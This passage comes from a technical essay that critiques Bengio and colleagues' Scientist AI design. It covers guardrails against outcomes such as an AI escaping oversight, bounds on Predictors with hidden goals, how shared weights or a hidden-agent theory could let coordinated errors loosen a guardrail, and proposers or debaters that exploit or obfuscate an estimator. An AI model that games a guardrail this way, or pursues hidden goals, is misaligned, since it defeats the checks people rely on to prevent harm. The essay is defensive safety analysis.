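Wording can cause shared errors too. When a listener at his talk asked which part of the programme might turn out to be hard, Bengio said the meaning of statements the system never observes directly could drift. For example, "the gate is safe" might come to mean something closer to "an inspector would call the gate safe". He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested tests that compare the Predictor's use of words with that of a normal language model. This drift would affect every sub-query that mentioned safety, so the answers might well agree with one another and look more reliable than they were.

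Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes become rare as training goes on. They choose a tolerance ρ and count a mistake when the Predictor gives a confident answer and the posterior doesn't support that confidence. With ρ = 0.1, a mistake is an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. The proof is short because they assume most of what it needs, namely that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the queries that users will ask.

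Two gaps remain even if the assumption holds. Failures that are rare across all queries can still cluster in the few queries that make up one problem. The guarantee also compares the Predictor only with the posterior, so an answer of 0.97 does not count as a failure if the limited data justify it, even if the statement is false.

A user can at least ask how good the calculation is, for example by asking for the probability that the posterior probability of an overflow is between 0.05 and 0.15. The prior and the data determine whether this statement is true. An answer of 0.6 would mean that the network hasn't worked out the posterior well, while an answer near 1 would mean that the remaining uncertainty is about the dam. This helps with errors due to limited computing power, but it can't reveal a bias in the data, which affects the posterior itself.

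### The coordinated-error argument

The Scientist AI design is mainly meant to avoid hidden goals. A system that only returns numbers can still influence the world if people act on them, and training might accidentally produce a network whose numbers are biased to promote some outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue that a bias towards seriously harmful outcomes is very unlikely, because a Predictor would need to give many wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

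Their argument involves a guardrail against a harmful event H that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold, which is the program around the Predictor, queries the Predictor for the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a set amount α or more, where a probability p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). A Predictor counts as dangerous if, with this guardrail in place, its released answers together still raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit, A_safe, compared with releasing nothing.

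Now consider what a dangerous Predictor has to do. A harm that a single mistake could cause is outside the argument. For the rest, the Predictor has to judge many harmful releases safe, and these false judgements have to be consistent with one another and with whatever explains them. Among randomly initialized networks with about the same training loss, meaning about the same overall distance from the posterior, only a small fraction should have errors in exactly that pattern. Training rewards closeness to the posterior and never the effects of released answers, so nothing in it points towards that fraction. This gives a bound:

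probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction.

Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful turns with each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio makes the same point with the game of Go. If only 1% of moves are good enough and a win takes about 100 moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

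Bengio and colleagues describe statelessness as a further mitigation against strategies that need a persistent state across queries. The 2025 paper makes the broader claim that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of the goal.

### Coordination without memory

Separate calls to a Predictor can make the same mistakes without passing any information between them, because they use the same weights. Those weights can contain a rule such as "give a low probability of harm whenever the danger builds up gradually", which each call will apply.

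This undermines the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which comes from multiplying 10,000 independent chances. If each error has probability 0.01 and nothing else is known, the probability that they all occur together can be as high as 0.01, when one flaw causes them all. If even one Predictor in a million had such a flaw, R_shell would be at least about 10⁻⁶ for that harm. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure only gives a sense of scale. But they also say nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice, so without independence there is no figure to replace it.

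Part of their reply is that the training objective must give some minimum weight to queries about harm, so a general tendency to underestimate harm would raise the loss and move the Predictor into a different comparison group. This is a good answer to a flaw that affects every kind of harm query, but a weaker one to a flaw that is narrow enough to add little to the training loss and still covers every query that matters for one particular harm.

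The rest of the reply is geometric. If each query is one dimension, a Predictor's errors form a direction in a very high-dimensional space, and only a few of the dimensions matter for H. If all directions are equally likely, very little of the total error usually falls on those few. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 dimensions matter, those 10 account for 1% of the total squared error on average. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the chance that they account for 10% or more is under 10⁻³¹.

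According to the appendix, the argument can fail if the errors that matter for harm lie along directions in which networks vary freely without much change in loss, because the exponent that makes dangerous Predictors rare "can collapse". Shared weights make this possibility worth taking seriously, since a small change to a network typically shifts its answers to many related queries together. The directions are then far from equally likely. The argument depends heavily on how unequal they are, which is an empirical question.

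The posterior itself could also introduce bias. It averages over theories of how the data arose, some of which might include a hidden agent with plans of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives two reasons to expect such theories to have little weight. Describing the agent takes extra bits, which lowers the theory's prior probability. Working out the agent's plans uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions elsewhere. The paper adds that this threat needs more research.

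Bengio and colleagues also reply that a theory containing a malicious agent predicts the harm the agent would do, so giving the theory more weight would raise the estimated risk and make the guardrail stricter. This works if the theory does predict the harm, but a theory that fitted past data well and falsely predicted little harm would lower the estimate and loosen the guardrail. Suppose all other theories put the risk of some action at 0.20 and this one puts it at 0. With half the weight, it would bring the average down to 0.10, and with 99% of the weight, to 0.002. Every call would have the same bias because it would average over the same theories with the same weights.

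The theorem would cover the error if the Predictor gave such a theory more weight than the data warranted. It would not help if the posterior itself gave the theory that weight, because it uses the posterior's own probabilities to measure harm. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

Finally, a query can carry the information that the Predictor isn't allowed to store. The 2025 paper notes that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the contents of x. It suggests either leaving the AI out of the query or assuming that the AI's output has no effect on the world. In the 2026 version, though, the context for a guardrail query may include earlier queries.

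Checking each release separately can't detect many small risks adding up. If 100 releases each raised the log-odds of H by 0.05 and the increases simply added, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would grow to about 1.5%, although every release might stay within a limit of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the guardrail keeps the total within bounds, and they leave methods such as a running risk budget to future work. Statelessness removes one way of coordinating harm, but it also requires something outside the Predictor to track the total risk.

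### Answers that return as inputs

The safety argument applies only to the Predictor, not to programs that use it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent. For example, a program could ask what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, do it, add the result to the context and ask again. The Predictor would still be stateless, but the loop would have a memory and a goal. Bengio accepts that anyone can build such a loop, but argues that the agency would then be in a program that people wrote on purpose, and that they can avoid it by not asking what an agent would do.

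Placing one sub-answer in the context of the next sub-query makes the system somewhat more like an agent, because it restores memory between otherwise stateless calls. The system still isn't an agent when it has no goal and nothing acts on the world between calls.

One loop is hard to avoid even with a single query, because publishing a forecast can change the event. Bengio and colleagues ask for a released value q that still holds once the Predictor has taken its release into account:

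q = Q(y | x, do(the system releases q as its answer))

Suppose the dam's operators clear the gate whenever the published probability of an overflow is 0.05 or more, which lowers the true probability from 0.10 to 0.01. They would clear the gate after a forecast of 0.10, which would then be too high, and do nothing after a forecast of 0.01, which would then be too low. No value satisfies the equation, so the Scaffold has to release one that comes close. In other cases several values satisfy it. For example, a forecast of a bank run would cause one and a reassuring forecast would prevent it, so choosing the number also means choosing the outcome. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to explicit, auditable rules in the Scaffold, such as preferring the value with the lower risk of harm.

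Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or systems in which several Predictors interact. It also doesn't show that an agent built around a Predictor is safe.

### What experiments would have to show

The July 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It gives requirements for converting sources into factual observations and communication acts, but no finished procedure. The Predictor it describes would not start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning one with their objective and data could provide evidence for comparison. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had so far used the proposed methods for approximating a posterior over theories only in particular domains, where the theories were short enough for networks far smaller than frontier models.

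One simple proposed test is to give the Predictor pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask if X is true or if someone said X, and check whether the answers differ when they should. Another is to paraphrase or translate a statement and check whether the answer changes. To test the safety bound, researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

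Answering a question from separate sub-queries depends on how often the errors on related sub-queries go in the same direction, which these tests would not measure directly. An experimenter could estimate this on questions with known answers by comparing the Predictor's errors on the parts of one problem with its errors on parts of unrelated problems.

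## Who chooses the sub-questions

The Predictor keeps no record of earlier calls, but the proposer chooses the question for each call. The proposer's input may include a draft answer, the results of earlier attempts, or a hint of what the user hopes to hear. Any of these can affect the final answer through the choice of questions, even though none of them reaches the Predictor.

### The Explainer and the generator

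Bengio and colleagues train a generative model, the Explainer, to propose the statements. The Predictor supplies their probabilities, so the paper describes the Explainer as "not an independent source of truth". In the dam example, the Explainer could propose "extreme rain comes" but could not raise its probability.

When the system answers a query, the Explainer saves computation by picking a few statements to average over. During training, it also affects which unobserved statements the Predictor learns about. The design requires the Explainer to propose every recorded claim as a possible fact, but no rule requires it to propose, for example, that an engineer who called extreme rain unlikely wanted to reassure the public. The Predictor would get little training on statements the Explainer rarely proposed, and statelessness would not prevent this because the effect is in the weights.

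Fornasiere and colleagues allow their generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trusted verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

The comparison works well for mathematical proofs, because a verifier that checks every step correctly won't accept a proof of a false theorem, whatever the prover's motives. A probability estimate has no equivalent check. If one choice of statements leads to 0.10 and another to 0.13, a reader can't tell from the numbers which choice was better.

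The July 2026 paper also uses Q(y | x) to mean the full prediction, including any average over the Explainer's statements. If a slanted choice of statements shifts that average, the shift counts as an error in Q, which the safety theorem is about. Under this definition, developers can leave the Explainer untrusted only if its choices make little difference to the answer.

### Why the choice would not matter with an exact posterior

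With an exact posterior, the choice makes no difference at all. Take any set of intermediate statements and let z run over every combination of their truth values. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

The sum adds up joint probabilities, as in the wet-lawn example, so it gives P(y | x) whatever the statements are about. The dam has an overflow probability of 0.10 by any of these routes:

| Intermediate statement | Calculation | Result |
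|---|---|---|
| Extreme rain comes | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.10 |
| The gate jams | 0.14 × 0.714 + 0.86 × 0 | 0.10 |
| The chief engineer was born on a Monday | 1/7 × 0.10 + 6/7 × 0.10 | 0.10 |

The statement about the engineer's birthday is useless but harmless, because the Predictor's answer about an overflow already accounts for rain and the gate. This holds only if the combiner queries the probability of an overflow given each value of z.

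The Predictor must also supply the probabilities of z, and the sum must include every combination. Under those conditions, a hostile proposer could waste computation but not change the answer.

A real Predictor returns estimates, so the calculation gives Σ Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z), which can vary with the choice of statements. The choice can therefore do harm only through estimation error, including the noise from using a limited number of random draws. For example, a program could produce either 0.5 or 0 by rerunning a single draw about extreme rain until it got a chosen result.

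This could easily happen with current language models. Potash worded some questions in three ways and measured the gap between each model's direct answer and the answer from its own decomposition. The gap varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.16 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or about 4 and 15 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

### Training a proposer

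A proposer that picked statements at random would rarely suggest a helpful one. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model to write useful intermediate text in proportion to its posterior probability. The July 2026 paper cites this work, which Bengio co-authored, when it compares the Explainer's proposals to chains of thought.

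Let X be a question, Y its answer and Z the text in between. The posterior probability of Z is

P(Z | X, Y) = P(X, Z, Y) / Σ P(X, Z′, Y), summed over every possible text Z′.

A language model can easily score a given Z by computing the probability of the whole text. Sampling Z from the posterior is much harder, because the normalizing sum covers every possible Z and the model writes Z before Y. Amortized inference does the difficult computation once, by training a second network to produce each Z about as often as the posterior requires. That network can then generate a Z for a new question in a single run.

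Hu and colleagues made the second network by fine-tuning a copy of the language model as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which is trained to generate each object with a probability proportional to its reward. In their work, the reward R is the probability of the whole text. If there are only two possible rationales and one has three times the reward of the other, a well-trained GFlowNet produces the higher-reward one 75% of the time, whereas a model trained to maximize reward may produce it every time.

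The training compares different places where the text could stop. A model that samples correctly satisfies

q(stop after token i) / q(continue to token j, then stop) = R(first i tokens) / R(first j tokens)

for every i < j, where q is the model's probability from token i onwards. The loss is the squared logarithm of the mismatch, added up over all such pairs.

Hu and colleagues first tried this on random numbers. They asked GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100, and its answers were far from uniform. Training with PPO, a common reward-maximizing method, taught it to give valid numbers but left them badly skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward. After GFlowNet training, the distribution was almost exactly uniform.

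They then compared the methods on harder tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model had to plan its steps around a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing sentence in a story, similarity to the original (BERTScore) | 0.094 | not tested | 0.184 |
| Subjective or objective review, 10 labelled examples | 64.3% | not tested | 71.4% |
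| Subjective or objective review, 50 labelled examples | 89.7% | not tested | 87.7% |
| Arithmetic with 4 numbers | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| Arithmetic with 5 numbers, more than in training | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

The advantage on reviews disappeared once there were 50 examples, but the advantage on arithmetic was large. PPO did badly there partly because the language model that provided the reward could not reliably tell good rationales from bad ones. PPO found texts that earned high rewards without containing valid calls to the calculator. A proposer trained to maximize a Predictor's score could exploit the Predictor's errors in the same way.

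Sampling in proportion to the reward reduces this risk, but a rationale that the scoring model overrates will still come up too often. Hu and colleagues say their method does not address hallucination or miscalibration in the underlying model. They tested no model with more than six billion parameters.

*FlowRL* (2025) and *GFlowRL* (2026) extend the idea by training reasoning models to match a distribution of rewards, so the models keep several good lines of reasoning instead of settling on one. *GFlowPO* (2026) uses a GFlowNet to search for good prompts.

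### Draft conclusions

Some proposers see the answer during training. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses hints about the correct answer to train a proposer to find reasoning traces that are more likely to lead to it. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) explains that this helps because traces sampled from a hard question alone may rarely lead to the right answer. Showing the proposer the answer makes sense in training, when the answer is known, but in use the proposer has only a draft answer, which may be wrong.

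Suppose the draft answer is that the dam will overflow, and the proposer samples an explanation for it. An overflow requires extreme rain, so the proposer always writes "extreme rain comes". If the system accepts this as true, it gets a probability of 0.5 for an overflow. If the draft answer is that the dam won't overflow, the proposer writes "extreme rain comes" only 11% of the time, and the average probability falls to about 0.06. Either draft moves the probability from 0.10 towards its own conclusion, which is self-conditioning even though the Predictor never sees the draft.

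The Scientist AI design prevents this error because the truth values come from Q(z | x) and the draft is not part of x. A draft could still influence which statements the Explainer proposes. After a draft that says the dam is safe, the Explainer might propose statements about recent maintenance and none about debris. This omission would be harmless with an exact posterior, but it could matter a lot if the Predictor underestimates the risk when no statement mentions debris.

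### Wording and omitted alternatives

A statement can have a low probability because it assumes something unlikely. "The engineers find the cause of the jam" is true only if the gate jams, which has probability 0.14. If the engineers find the cause of half of all jams, the statement has probability 0.07, and so does "the engineers fail to find the cause of the jam". Someone who saw only the first statement's probability might think the engineers were incompetent, although it is low mainly because the gate probably won't jam. Moving the assumption into the context prevents this misreading. Given that the gate jams, the engineers find the cause with probability 0.5.

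Leaving out an alternative can do more damage. Suppose the gate jammed last year and there are three possible causes.

| Cause of last year's jam | Probability | Probability of another jam this year |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rust | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Faulty motor | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The probability of another jam is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.27. If the proposer lists only debris and rust, and the combiner rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the answer is 0.09 / 0.7, or about 0.13.

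True-or-false statements avoid the rescaling mistake because the case where neither debris nor rust was the cause stays in the sum, with a probability of 0.3. But the Predictor then has to estimate the chance of another jam in that case when no one has mentioned the motor. An exact posterior would include the motor automatically, while a network's quick estimate might not.

### Picking the highest of ten estimates

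Suppose ten decompositions are equally good, and each gives the correct posterior plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Someone who picks one without looking at the answers gets the correct value on average, but someone who picks the one with the highest answer gets a value that is too high on average.

The highest error is below tσ only if all ten errors are, which has probability Φ(t)¹⁰, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With φ for the standard normal density, the expected value of the highest error is

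σ × ∫ t × 10 × φ(t) × Φ(t)⁹ dt ≈ 1.54σ.

| Number of estimates to choose from | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average upward bias, in units of σ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

If each estimate for the dam has a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of ten estimates will be about 0.146 on average, and the lowest about 0.054. The same Predictor could therefore support a report that puts the risk near 15% or one that puts it near 5%, and both reports would contain only sub-answers it actually gave.

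The highest estimate is also misleadingly consistent. It is above the true value 1,023 times out of 1,024, and its standard deviation is only 0.59σ. Repeating the whole procedure with fresh errors would therefore give results that agree with one another more closely than single estimates chosen without looking at their values.

This can happen even when no one intends to mislead. A user might try several decompositions and keep the one that seems most sensible, or developers might reward a proposer whenever raters like the final answer. If the decompositions vary in quality, the highest estimate is more likely to come from one with large errors.

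Picking the highest estimate does less harm when the errors are partly shared. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the bias falls to 1.54σ × √(1 − r), or 0.77σ when r is 0.75. But the estimates also differ less, so there is less to gain by choosing among them.

### Proposers that try to mislead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies proposers that try to win an argument. The setting is AI debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about a question and human judgement settles the result. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent couldn't find the false one, even if both knew one existed.

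Suppose exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Each then has a 0.99 probability of being true. Someone who checked them one at a time would see 100 near-certain steps leading to a false conclusion.

In the new protocol, a prover breaks the main claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator, without using much more computation than the prover, can give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, so a dishonest prover loses on average.

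The protocol achieves this by rejecting some correct arguments. An honest prover needs a stable decomposition, one where small changes to the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion. If all 100 subclaims were true, each would deserve a probability of 1 instead of 0.99. An estimator that can't reliably detect such a small difference can't tell the sound argument from the flawed one, so the protocol accepts neither.

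This supports part of what Fornasiere and colleagues claim. A system can use an untrusted proposer, but in this proof it also needs an estimator trained against the proposer, and it has to reject fragile arguments. No such estimator is trained against the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues rely on the training objective instead. They argue that if a rationale looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, its probabilities must be inconsistent, which the objective penalizes. This protection is limited by the quality of the training on the queries in question.

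A system could use the stability test without the debate. It would change each sub-answer by a likely error and measure how far the final answer moves. Changing the probability of extreme rain by 0.02 moves the dam's overflow probability by only 0.01, but an argument with 100 steps could easily fail the test.

### Fixing, averaging and reversing the questions

The simplest remedy is to commit to a decomposition before anyone sees an answer, then report the result whatever it is. In the ten-estimate example, this removes the 1.54σ bias and leaves an ordinary error of σ.

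Hiding the answers from the proposer doesn't help if it can predict the Predictor's errors. After enough training, a proposer might learn which statements tend to produce high answers and choose them without seeing any answers to the current question. Some errors seem regular enough to learn. In Potash's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct and decomposed answers matched almost exactly on most items but differed consistently on a few. Drawing the decomposition at random from a list compiled independently of the proposer would make such errors harder to exploit.

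Another remedy is to use several decompositions and average all the results, including the inconvenient ones. If ten decompositions have independent errors, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32σ and no bias. If the errors are correlated at 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.88σ, so averaging barely helps.

Potash's figures allow a rough estimate of how much averaging over different wordings could help. If the noise is independent across wordings, the typical gap between direct and decomposed answers after averaging n wordings is about √(persistent part² + wording noise² / n).

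| Model | Wording noise | Persistent part | Gap with 1 wording | Gap with 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

All values are in log-odds, and the last two columns are calculated from the others. Adding more wordings would never bring Gemini's gap below 0.28. GLM's persistent part is small enough that it might be zero.

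A system can also ask the network about both a statement and its negation. Suppose the statement's true probability is p and the network overestimates the probability of any statement it receives by b. It returns p + b for the statement and 1 − p + b for the negation. These add up to 1 + 2b, so the system can calculate b, and averaging the first answer with 1 minus the second gives p. For the dam, if the answers were 0.14 and 0.94, the system would average 0.14 and 0.06 to get the correct 0.10. But if the network overestimates the probability of an overflow however the question is phrased, it might return 0.14 and 0.86. These add up to 1, so the system would not detect the error.

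The second kind of error seems to matter more in current models. In Potash's tests, probabilities that should have added up to 1 were off by a median of at most 0.02 in every model, including those whose direct and decomposed answers often disagreed. Asking both ways takes little compute, but it would have caught few of those disagreements.

Even a decomposition chosen fairly may not improve the answer. Potash set the decompositions in advance, but the decomposed answer was closer to the truth than the direct one only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Using whichever answer looks better in each case would bring back the bias from picking among estimates. A rule to always report the average of the two, adopted before the developers see either answer, would avoid this bias and fit Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the Scaffold's rules be explicit and auditable.

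## Combining sub-answers with the rules of probability

The simplest combiner is a formula that takes the Predictor's numbers and returns another number. It produces no text that could influence a later query, and the same sub-answers always give the same result. But a formula can't make up for missing sub-answers, and the obvious set of questions about the dam leaves out the most important one.

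### Why separate probabilities are not enough

The dam overflows if extreme rain comes and the gate jams. Suppose the system asks about each event separately. The probability of extreme rain is 0.2. The marginal probability of a jam is

P(S) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The correct probability of an overflow is 0.10, but multiplying the two answers gives 0.028. Multiplying marginals is correct only for statistically independent events, and here extreme rain causes most jams.

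No other formula could fix this, because the two marginals don't determine the answer. Let j be the probability that both events happen. The marginals then determine every other probability in terms of j.

| | Gate jams | Gate works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme rain | j | 0.20 − j | 0.20 |
| No extreme rain | 0.14 − j | 0.66 + j | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

A probability can't be negative, so j lies between 0 and 0.14. If j is 0, the gate never jams in extreme rain and the dam is safe. If j is 0.14, every jam happens in extreme rain and causes an overflow. Both situations fit the two sub-answers perfectly. For any two statements, the same reasoning gives

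max(0, P(R) + P(S) − 1) ≤ P(R and S) ≤ min(P(R), P(S)).

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. The distance between them is the smallest of P(R), P(S), 1 − P(R) and 1 − P(S), so the marginals nearly determine the joint probability when either statement is almost certain to be true or false. If ten statements each have probability 0.999, the probability that they are all true is between 0.99 and 0.999. If each has probability 0.9, the range is 0 to 0.9, and the product, about 0.35, is only one possible value.

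A cautious system could report the range. But the dam's operators clear the gate whenever the risk reaches 0.05, so they couldn't use a range of 0 to 0.14 to decide whether to clear it.

### Conditional queries

One conditional query is enough to settle the matter. By the chain rule,

P(R and S) = P(R) × P(S | R) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

If the system also asks for P(S | not R), it can fill in the whole table. The law of total probability then gives the marginal probability of a jam, which is the sum of 0.2 × 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.05 above.

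These queries are still stateless, since each one conditions on a case without asserting that it holds. Because the program queries both cases, it would make the same calls whatever probability the Predictor gave to extreme rain. The Predictor's estimate of 0.2 is used only afterwards, as a weight in the sum. So if the combiner is a formula and the program covers every case, the Predictor's answers cannot influence one another.

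The weights have to match the question. Suppose the operators learn that the gate has jammed. That raises the probability of extreme rain to 0.71, and the probability of an overflow with it. Now suppose instead that a repair crew bolts the gate shut for the season. This has nothing to do with the weather, so the probability of an overflow is only 0.2. The first calculation weights each case z by P(z | x), where x is the statement that the gate is stuck. The second uses P(z):

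P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z).

This formula is called the back-door adjustment. It is correct if z covers everything that influences both x and y, and x doesn't influence z. *PROPHET* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses a sum of this form to estimate how much a news event affects the probability of a later one. Language models estimate ordinary probabilities better than the effects of interventions, so *PROPHET* asks a model for the probabilities and computes the effect with the formula. Potash also tested the back-door adjustment, and current models' direct answers about interventions almost always agreed with the sums computed from their separate answers. The test was easy because the prompt included a table with all the necessary counts.

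### The number of cases

With k true-or-false statements there are 2ᵏ cases. The program needs 2ᵏ − 1 queries to compute the probability of every case by the chain rule, and another 2ᵏ for the probability of the answer in each case. *PROPHET* has the same exponential growth, because its sum runs over every combination of the neighbouring events. Ten neighbours would mean 1,024 combinations, with two estimates for each.

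Most statements about the world don't depend directly on most others, and a causal graph takes advantage of this. The graph has an arrow from each statement to those it directly affects, and the statements with arrows into a given statement are its parents. The probability of a whole case is then

P(s₁, …, sₖ) = P(s₁ | parents of s₁) × … × P(sₖ | parents of sₖ).

Each statement needs one query for every combination of its parents' values, however many other statements there are.

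| Intermediate statements | Cases | Queries without a graph | Queries if no statement has more than two parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | at most 39 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | at most 79 |

The number of cases in the sum stays the same, but a computer can add a million products in well under a second. A million calls to a large network would take far more computation. In many sparse graphs, the program can also shorten the calculation by summing over one statement at a time.

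For example, suppose extreme rain affects the gate only through debris (D), with these probabilities:

P(D | R) = 0.8  P(D | not R) = 0.08  P(S | D) = 0.625  P(S | not D) = 0

With the graph, the program needs only two queries about the gate, one with debris and one without, instead of one for each of the four combinations of rain and debris. The results agree with the earlier figures, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.08 × 0.625 = 0.05.

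Leaving out an arrow makes a claim about the world that can be wrong. Suppose the graph has no path from rain to the gate. The program then queries P(S) instead of P(S | R), multiplies 0.2 by 0.14, and reports 0.028. Unlike a bad choice of intermediate statements, a bad graph can give the wrong result even when every answer from the Predictor is exactly right.

In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer can suggest a graph along with the statements, so it would need more supervision than if it only chose statements. The Predictor can provide some of that supervision. To check whether rain affects the gate other than through debris, the program can query it for P(S | D and R) and P(S | D and not R) and compare them. Checking every missing arrow in every case would take about as many queries as using no graph, so a practical system would have to check a sample.

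### Sampling the cases

When there are too many cases to list, a program can sample them, as the Predictor does in its slower mode. It draws a truth value for each statement in turn, supposing the values already drawn, and then asks for the probability of y given all of them. After N rounds, the estimate is

(1/N) × [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_N)],

where each z is one complete set of sampled values. This is a Monte Carlo estimate. For 20 statements, 100 rounds take 2,100 queries instead of the two million needed to cover every case without a graph.

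If one round has standard deviation σ, the average of N independent rounds has standard deviation σ/√N. For the dam, σ is 0.20.

| Rounds | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The number of statements doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if it changes σ.

Within each round, every later query assumes the values already drawn, so commitment to those values returns. But it ends with the round, and averaging across rounds gives each value roughly the weight it should have.

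Averaging removes only sampling noise. If the correct value of P(S | R) were 0.3 but the Predictor output 0.5, the estimate would converge to 0.10 with more rounds, instead of the correct 0.06.

Rare cases are a more practical difficulty. Suppose there is a 0.001 probability of a hidden crack that would make the dam fail. There is about a 90% chance that the crack never turns up in 100 rounds, and the estimate then leaves it out. If it turns up once, the program overstates its contribution tenfold. A program that listed the cases would give the crack its proper weight of 0.001.

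A standard remedy is importance sampling, which draws important cases more often than they would normally occur and reduces their weight to compensate. For the dam, the program could draw extreme rain in half the rounds instead of a fifth, and multiply the results of those rounds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Each round then contributes either 0.2 or 0, with equal probability. The mean is still 0.10, but the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so the program needs only a quarter as many rounds for the same precision. The program could also list the cases for the few statements that matter most and sample the rest.

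Because the queries are stateless, the program can store each answer and reuse it whenever the same query comes up. In the two-variable version of the dam, 100 rounds of sampling involve only three different queries, so listing the cases takes no more queries than sampling and has no sampling noise.

### The probability of an argument

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system that computes conditional probabilities and explains its answers, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify each argument in detail. If the probability of each step supposes that the earlier steps hold, the chain rule gives the probability of the whole argument as their product. For the argument that extreme rain will come, wash debris down the river and jam the gate, this is

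0.2 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.10.

However, the probability that the gate jams is 0.14, because debris can also arrive without extreme rain, and that route contributes 0.8 × 0.08 × 0.625 = 0.04. The product along one argument is the probability that its conclusion comes true in that particular way, so it can't be higher than the probability of the conclusion and may be much lower. To get the full probability, the combiner has to add the probabilities of all the routes without counting any route twice.

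This also means that a detailed argument gets a lower product than a vague one, because each uncertain step lowers the product further. Adding a plausible intermediate event to a story makes it less probable, even though readers may be more inclined to believe it.

### Why splitting helps an imperfect predictor

Splitting a question can only help if the Predictor estimates the parts better than the whole. Prystawski and colleagues studied when this happens by comparing several ways of estimating the probability of one variable from another:

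- In direct prediction, the model gives the probability in one step.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers choose intermediate variables that separate the two. The model samples a value for each in turn, then estimates the target. The result is an average over several such runs.
- In free generation, the model also chooses which intermediate variables to use.

Scaffolded generation is the Monte Carlo procedure described above, with the statements chosen in advance. In free generation, a single network acts as both proposer and Predictor.

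The theorem about chains of variables assumes a training objective that rewards accuracy but also pulls every probability towards an even split among the possible values. For neighbouring variables, the best model under this objective gives a mixture of the true probability and the even split. It gives exactly the even split for variables that never appear together in training, because no data counteract the pull. Going through the intermediate variables is less biased because the estimate for each link partly reflects the true probability.

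A small example shows the size of the effect. Take three true-or-false variables in a chain, A, B and C, with

P(B | A) = 0.9  P(C | B) = 0.9  P(C | not B) = 0.1.

The true value of P(C | A) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose that what the model has learned about neighbours is 80% truth and 20% even split, so it gives 0.82, 0.82 and 0.18 for the three probabilities. Its direct estimate of P(C | A) is 0.5, which is off by 0.32. Going through B gives

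0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70,

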